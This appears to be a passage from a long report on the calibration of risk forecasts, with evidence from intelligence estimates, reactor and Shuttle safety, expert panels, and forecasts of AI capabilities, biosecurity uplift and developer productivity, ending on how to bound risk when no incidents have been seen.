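The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were overconfident, and that even the best of them explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the two results were comparable. Many of Tetlock's questions had looked five or more years ahead, while 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. The Canadian analysts also had to answer for their work, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous.

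Tetlock and Mellers also thought the Canadian questions might have been easy. More than half of the forecasts had perfect or nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01. Specialists had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the event, and it is unclear what the questions were harder than. Weather is easier to predict in Phoenix, where it changes little, than in St Louis, so a good score in one city is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do in the other.

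### A classified prediction market

US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network. Participants traded shares in possible events, using points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the market's probability for the event. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 well-regarded intelligence reports, using 99 questions drawn from the reports.

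The scorers could score classified forecasts because they worked inside the system. Most of the questions had precise rules. In a fictional example, a "lethal confrontation" between two groups required at least 100 deaths within a week, including at least ten on each side. The market's administrators looked for confirmation from the BBC, Reuters or *The Economist*, or from at least two independent reports, and the rules also allowed classified reporting. The administrators used their discretion for 28 loosely worded questions. They could not resolve two of the original 105 questions, and the researchers lost another four through a mistake in distributing them.

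The reports contained phrases such as "we cannot rule out" where the researchers needed numbers. Five experienced analysts therefore read the reports and estimated the probability each report implied for each question, though no analyst covered them all. The reports' forecasts missed the outcome by 42 percentage points on average, and the market's forecasts missed by 30. The table shows how often the events happened.

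| Stated probability | Questions (reports) | Share that happened | Questions (market) | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Only about 18 of the 99 events (18%) happened. If every forecast lay in the middle of its band, the average probability was 43% in the reports and 35% in the market, so both sets of forecasts were far too high on average.

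The market's probabilities were too high both for events it gave a 60% to 80% chance and for those it gave a 20% to 40% chance. This made it overconfident in the first range but underconfident in the second, where lower probabilities would have scored better.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the finding that the market had beaten the reports. The five readers had written down their own forecasts before estimating what the reports implied, and Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of numbers. He argued that the readers had partly substituted their own opinions for the reports'. Some correlation would appear even with perfectly neutral readers, because both numbers concern the same events, so 0.52 overstates the problem. His other finding is harder to explain away:

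| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Probability implied by the report | 0.252 |
| Reader's own forecast before reading | 0.194 |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast after reading | 0.150 |

Individual analysts did as well as the market without trading. By comparison, someone who answered 18% to every question would have scored about 0.15, although nobody knew that base rate in advance.

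Some of the reports' poor performance may have come from their wording. On 83 questions, at least two readers estimated the probability that the same report implied, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of Canadian research and also found that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted verbal probabilities for themselves. A safety assessor who writes that misuse is "unlikely" may be well calibrated, but the executives who read her report may infer a different probability from the one she meant.

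### Secret nuclear weapons programmes

It is harder to establish whether a government secretly intends to build nuclear weapons than whether it has started a war. US intelligence agencies assessed such intentions throughout the late 1950s and 1960s. The political scientist Nicholas Miller scored 199 of these assessments against what scholars later concluded about each country, and published the details in his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. Another 54 were too vague to test.

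The early estimates were poor. In 1957 and 1958, the agencies treated 14 predictions of this kind as certain, but only 43% were correct. From 1960 to 1966, they treated 31 as certain, and 94% were correct. Calibration improved at lower probabilities too. Events that the agencies gave a 75% chance happened 35% of the time in the earlier period and 76% in the later one.

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. He found little support for several other explanations, including changes of staff, new spy satellites and vaguer predictions. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, but they had already improved by 1960, so the analysts can't have been relying mainly on final results. They may have noticed that countries they had expected to seek weapons were showing few signs of doing so.

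Historians disagree about which governments were pursuing weapons, so it is open to argument which assessments were correct. When Miller used a different scholar's list, the share of correct assessments still rose from 49% to 83%. But even in the better years, from 1960 to 1966, three of the 35 predictions that gave an event no chance at all were wrong. For anyone assessing catastrophic risks, these errors matter more than a good average.

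### Security officials without time to analyse

The largest study of national security officials found severe overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, all of them students at defence colleges and similar institutions. They gave more than 60,000 estimates, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

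Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. An assessor may therefore think a system is more likely to be dangerous when asked for the chance that it is dangerous than when asked for the chance that it is safe.

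These were quick survey answers, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition rather than of finished intelligence work. That could explain much of the contrast with Canada, where analysts chose their words over days or weeks and managers reviewed the result. Respondents did no better on the survey's forecasting questions than on its factual ones, so the use of factual questions probably doesn't explain the contrast.

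Friedman also had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 in the control group (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from expressing less certainty. The same training would probably have made the Canadian analysts' scores worse, because they were already underconfident.

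### Reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of an accident that had not yet happened at a large commercial plant. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 was the first comprehensive attempt. A team led by Norman Rasmussen broke possible accidents at two American reactors into chains of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a pump that would not start. The team estimated the chance of each failure from data and judgement, then combined these estimates. Its central estimate was one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, with an upper bound of about one per 3,300 years.

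In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not say whether the central estimate of reactor accident risk was too high or too low, but it was certain that the range around the estimate was too narrow, which was in effect a finding of overconfidence. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in March 1979.

Reactors worldwide have accumulated roughly 20,000 years of operation, about a quarter of them in the United States. Whether the record contradicts WASH-1400 depends on which events one counts. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least the observed number of events if WASH-1400's central estimate was right and the events were independent.

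| What is counted | Events | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance under WASH-1400's central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Major accidents worldwide (with Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

The 0.4% is less damning than it looks because three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled them all, so their failures were not independent. Chernobyl had a Soviet design quite unlike the two reactors in the study, so many analysts would leave it out. Others would add older accidents in which part of a core melted, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, and reach a higher rate. Plants have also changed since 1975, partly because of the accidents.

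Analysts who calculate the meltdown rate immediately after an accident will tend to overestimate it. Just after the Fukushima accident in 2011, five reactors had melted down in about 14,500 reactor-years of experience worldwide. That was a rate of one per 2,900 reactor-years, slightly above WASH-1400's upper bound. The rate is now within the bound because about 15 more years have passed without another meltdown.

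The record suggests that the central estimate was too low, but there have been too few accidents to tell by how much. Near misses provide more data, but using them also requires modelling how close each one came to disaster. WASH-1400 did better at identifying what might go wrong. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance and the operators misread what was happening.

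### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle estimates are easier to check because the fleet flew 135 missions and lost two. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the first loss, that of *Challenger* in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lower ones.

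Feynman observed that if the risk of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The fleet actually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 39% if the true risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, and less than one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

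Not every engineer's estimate was close, however. Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Management again said 1 in 100,000.

Before *Challenger*, the flight record could hardly have settled the argument. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which was almost certain if the managers were right but also had a 79% chance of happening if the risk of losing a Shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100. There was also evidence from other rockets. Feynman reported that an Air Force range safety officer had reviewed the history of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. Even allowing for better parts and inspection, Feynman doubted that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was achievable.

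NASA analysts later recalculated the risk using what the agency had learned about the Shuttle's faults over three decades. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. If so, even the engineers who said 1 in 100 had been too optimistic about the early flights by a factor of ten. The later figures are also estimates, and the analysts knew about both accidents when they made them. They fit the record reasonably well, since a 1 in 10 chance of disaster on each of the first 25 flights would give about a 27% chance of losing no more than one.

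Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect NASA's funding, or they may have believed the number because they were so poorly informed by their engineers. Only the second would be a failure of calibration. An official who privately believes 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 100,000 is being dishonest, and training in probability would not correct that.

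### Expert panels with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts answer seed questions from their own field alongside the questions being studied. Each expert usually gives a median and a 90% range, and the organisers compare the seed answers with the true values. The resulting database covers subjects from volcanoes to food safety, so it depends less on the habits of any one profession.

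In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed 33 of these studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. About 70% of the 320 experts failed the statistical test at the usual 5% level, meaning that a well-calibrated expert would give answers as poor as theirs less than one time in 20.

With few seed questions, the test is fairly lenient. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, nine of the true values should fall inside them, but she can pass with only six if the other four are split evenly between too high and too low. With five she fails. She would also fail if all ten true values fell inside her ranges but above her medians, because she would have underestimated every quantity, even though her ranges were not too narrow. The failure rate is therefore evidence of widespread miscalibration, of which overconfidence is only one form.

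*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, published by Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi in 2021, tested whether the better experts had just been lucky. By then the data covered 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The researchers shuffled the answers at random among the experts on each panel and recalculated the scores. The real scores varied much more between experts than the shuffled scores did, so luck could not explain the differences.

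That result makes it worth looking for the better experts, but credentials are a poor guide to who they are, since all the experts had been chosen for their knowledge of the field. Most of them had little practice in stating ranges, and some of the 70% might have passed after a few rounds of feedback. None of the seed questions could test how well an expert would judge the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

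### Why some records are better than others

Overconfidence is common in these records but not universal. It was severe in the surveys of officials, and the Shuttle managers' figure is an extreme example if they believed it. The Canadian analysts tended to be underconfident, and the US prediction market mainly overestimated how much would happen. An AI company would therefore need to look at its own assessors' record before correcting their estimates. Friedman advises officials to treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, but the best adjustment for the Canadian analysts was roughly the opposite, making their estimates more extreme.

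The evidence from these fields is mixed on whether routine scoring improves calibration, though the weather forecasters' record suggests it does. The Canadian analysts did well without systematic feedback, while traders in the US market overestimated many probabilities despite clear feedback. Scoring does reliably show the direction of the error. Most intelligence organisations do not keep score, as Mandel and Irwin point out, so they cannot tell whether their analysts need to be bolder or more cautious.

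Accountability may explain more of the Canadian result. The analysts had to defend their judgements to people who might disagree, while Friedman's officials only answered a survey. Such pressure can also make analysts too cautious. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that constant reminders to beware of overconfidence may produce underconfidence and leave decision makers with assessments too vague to use.

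It also matters whom the experts answer to. The Shuttle managers were accountable to a government that wanted regular launches, so they had little reason to give a high estimate of the risk. Clinical researchers have a similar interest in the success of their own trials. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, they gave their trials an average 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did, and a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 43% did. They still had moderate skill at telling which trials would achieve their main scientific goal, so they were not ignorant of their subject, and enthusiasm may have misled them as much as self-interest.

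None of these studies can separate the effect of incentives from the effect of question difficulty. The Canadian analysts had sceptical readers and short deadlines, while the Shuttle managers had a stake in the answer and a machine with very little flight history. A fair comparison would ask people with different incentives the same questions. AI developers could approximate this by asking their product managers, their safety teams and outside evaluators for estimates before each release, and recording the answers before anyone sees the others'.

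## How accurate were forecasts about AI once the answers were known?

Forecasts about AI have a much shorter record than weather forecasts or intelligence estimates. Most AI forecasts with known answers date from 2022 or later, and they mainly concern test scores and experiments rather than harm.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest collection of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more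 accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
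| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. All four results fell in roughly the top fifth of the superforecasters' probability distributions. If the results were independent, a well-calibrated group would see this about once in 600 times. But the same improvement in language models contributed to all four, and if they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be about one in five.

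The olympiad question also has the early-resolution bias that Lehmann found on Metaculus. Forecasters were predicting the year AI would win gold, so the question could be answered by 2025 only if AI won early. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for domain experts, which are still clear underestimates.

The domain experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Taken together, the results probably favour the experts by about three to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that counts the same surprise four times.

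Domain experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over the full set of questions. One reason may be that the experts also expected rapid progress in climate technology, which did not come. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

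Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change does well on such questions, but it would be useless to a safety assessor because it would give an AI catastrophe zero probability.

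Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than the no-change rule, and none that they were more accurate than the trend. A median cancels errors in different directions but does little to correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to need many more years to win an olympiad gold medal.

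### Can a good record identify the right experts?

In the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

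Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, so it is tempting to trust whichever group has been more accurate on questions that already have answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to domain experts' higher ones, partly because of what it called "scant evidence" that superforecasters had been more accurate elsewhere.

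The 2025 results weaken that argument. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A government that consulted only the most accurate forecasters would therefore get roughly the same typical estimate of AI risk as one that consulted all of them.

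Giving the two sides equal weight also does little to solve the problem, because the result depends more on the method of averaging than on anything the forecasters know. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric average (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%.

Short-run skill may still be relevant despite the near-zero correlations. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, which pulls a correlation towards zero. Only some of the questions concerned AI, and someone who forecasts energy prices well may have no special insight into language models. But even a strong correlation would not have settled the dispute about 2100, because it would have shown only what good short-run forecasters believe about the distant future, and they could still be wrong.

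The finding does not support the higher estimates of risk. It also does not affect the 2023 analysis's other reasons for preferring the lower ones, which were that the most worried participants showed signs of a pessimistic bias and that the less worried were better at predicting other participants' answers.

### A virology test that AI passed early

Experts on biological risk made a similar error about AI progress in a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. The study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%.

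The researchers then asked how that risk would change if AI gained each of thirteen capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert thought this would raise the annual risk to 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect it to happen until after 2030.

By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team of virologists in a comparison by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

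Part of the experts' error may have been about the present rather than the future. AI models may already have been near or past the threshold when the experts answered, but nobody could tell because no one had yet measured how well a top human team would do and compared the results.

It is harder to say how badly calibrated the experts were. Of the thirteen capabilities, AI had definitely reached one and probably another, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. The other eleven forecasts were still unresolved. If each capability had a 10% chance of arriving by then, one or two early arrivals would have been normal. A median date after 2030 suggests that the experts gave the virology result far less than a 10% chance, which would make their forecasts look worse, but one early result out of thirteen cannot show that all the dates were too late.

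### Novices in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows, but the worry about biological weapons is that a model might help an untrained person do laboratory work. Researchers have run a large trial to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI system.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the others had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces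 of DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the ratio between them, along with the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they planned the trial.

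| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumed by the trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. That ranking depends on comparing success rates. The virologists were much too optimistic about novices in general, but they expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, which was closer to the result than the superforecasters' forecast.

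Chance could explain why the forecasts for people without AI were too high, but it is very unlikely to explain the forecasts for people with AI. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, and a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded. A true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes less than once in a million trials, and even the superforecasters' 16% would do so only about once in 280.

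The trial gives weaker evidence about the size of the uplift, because few people in either group succeeded. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that most forecasting groups expected. The result is clearer in percentage points. The median forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 points, while the trial is compatible with anything from roughly a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise. Forecasters therefore overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but may not have been far wrong about how much AI multiplies their chances.

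Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models available to participants included o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used AI also seem to have learned from experience that it was less helpful than they had thought. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less confident that it was helping, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single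 AI model.

### What the trial did to estimates of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues had also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, so they were only slightly less worried than the rest.

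Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 best predictors. The estimates also moved closer together, but some of this agreement may reflect social influence, because participants had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

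Forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, compared with 0.3% before. The imagined fivefold increase in novices' success rate only about doubled their estimate. This modest change makes sense if novices' laboratory skills are only one of several things that determine the risk.

In the earlier study, the median expert said that the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the virology test. Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3 had done so, and the median was still 0.3%. The second survey had different respondents and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and some people may not have heard about o3. But the comparison raises the possibility that experts do not revise their estimates as they say they will. A company that relies on a statement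 like "we would be much more worried if the model could do X" should ask the experts again once the model can do X.

Forecasters also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, which suggests that forecasters had anchored on the one result they had just seen.

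### Developers who felt faster

Software developers made an even clearer error about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one.

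| Forecast or result | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% longer, so every group was wrong about the direction. The experts had a financial incentive to be accurate, although the scoring rule was not quite proper because the payment could not fall below zero. This flaw probably mattered little, because an expert who forecast a 38% reduction would still have earned about $20 of a possible $50.

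The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they badly misjudged how AI would affect the time either took. Doing the work barely changed their view of AI's effect, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

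Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, so the AI had less to contribute, and the projects were large and had demanding standards. The result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code, and the tools tested are now more than a year old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero.

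METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the trial was missing some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore left out many of the cases in which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. Lower pay may also have put some developers off.

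The original developers' forecast of a 24% reduction is well inside the interval for the returning group. The forecast was wrong for early 2025 but might have been about right for the end of the year.

Evidence from 2026 suggests larger effects, but most of it again relies on people's beliefs about their own work. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected that to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects.

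Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that AI had more than doubled researchers' total output. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the argument.

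### An expert panel with open questions

The institute also surveys a fixed group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched publicly in November 2025 and plans to run for three years. Most of the AI forecasts published so far concern the end of 2026 or later, but actual developments have already exceeded a few.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of the best score by an AI model on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

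As a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, which makes the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks less certain. The expert forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score on any version of the set, so luck can raise the answer but not lower it.

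The panel's forecasts were closer for the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR measures this as the time a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026, when the best figure was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

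On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two. With more than seven months left in the year, even slow progress would take the figure past all three.

Both comparisons have the same early-resolution bias as the olympiad question, so they are not yet a fair test of the panel's accuracy.

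Panelists seem to be adjusting their forecasts. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These estimates can't be scored before 2040. Some other questions may never have a purely factual answer. For example, the panel's question about artificial general intelligence is whether most panelists will agree that it exists.

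### Do experts underestimate tests and overestimate effects?

Together, the results suggest that forecasters underestimate how quickly AI will improve on tests and overestimate how much it will help people in practice. The same expert could make both errors, failing to foresee that o3 would match the best virologists and wrongly assuming that a model with that ability would turn many novices into competent laboratory workers.

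Seven results suggest that forecasters underestimated progress: the tournament's four, the virology test, the programming problems and METR's task lengths. Four of these became known early in a way that favours underestimates, so only the three tournament scores with fixed dates avoid that bias. All seven also reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and the same institute collected all the forecasts, so they are closer to one large surprise than to seven separate ones. The underestimate is still probably real.

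The evidence that experts overestimate AI's practical effects comes from only two trials, one with 16 developers and one in which nine novices succeeded. Both tested models from the first eight months of 2025. The follow-up to the developer trial suggests that some of the expected benefit may have arrived later than predicted. If so, the same forecasters could soon underestimate it.

The overestimate may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. The tournament's experts were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which have to work in factories rather than on tests. People may find it easier to imagine a technology working than to foresee the obstacles.

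If the pattern holds, a safety assessor cannot correct for it just by raising or lowering her overall estimate of the risk. She might give a model a 20% chance of reaching a dangerous capability within a year, and think that reaching it would add one percentage point to the chance of a serious incident. Her estimate of the added risk would then be 0.2 points. If the true figures were 80% and 0.25 points, the added risk would still be 0.2 points, so her estimate would be right even though both figures behind it were wrong by a factor of four. If she then corrected only the capability forecast in light of benchmark results, her estimate would rise to 0.8 points, four times too high.

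None of these studies scored a forecast of an AI catastrophe that happened. The tournament's resolved questions included some about biological and nuclear weapons, but the unlikely events in the set did not occur. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would count heavily in the experts' favour on the pace of AI, but it would not test their estimates of the harm from AI.

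Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would not test those estimates much either. If the concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, only about two percentage points would fall before 2030.

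## What can be concluded when few or no serious incidents have been seen?

Suppose a developer has made 300 deployments and knows of no serious incident. The true risk is almost certainly still above zero. If each deployment independently has a chance p of an incident, the chance of no incidents in n deployments is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 deployments, the 95% upper bound on the risk per deployment is therefore about 1%.

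In a 1983 paper on medical risks, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

The bound means that a risk above 1% would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is easy to mistake for a 95% chance that the risk is below 1%, but that chance also depends on how probable each level of risk was before the evidence came in. A Bayesian analysis makes those initial probabilities, called the prior, explicit.

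One convenient family of priors works as if the assessor had already seen some imaginary deployments. Her estimate after the real ones is:

(imaginary incidents + real incidents) / (imaginary deployments + real deployments)

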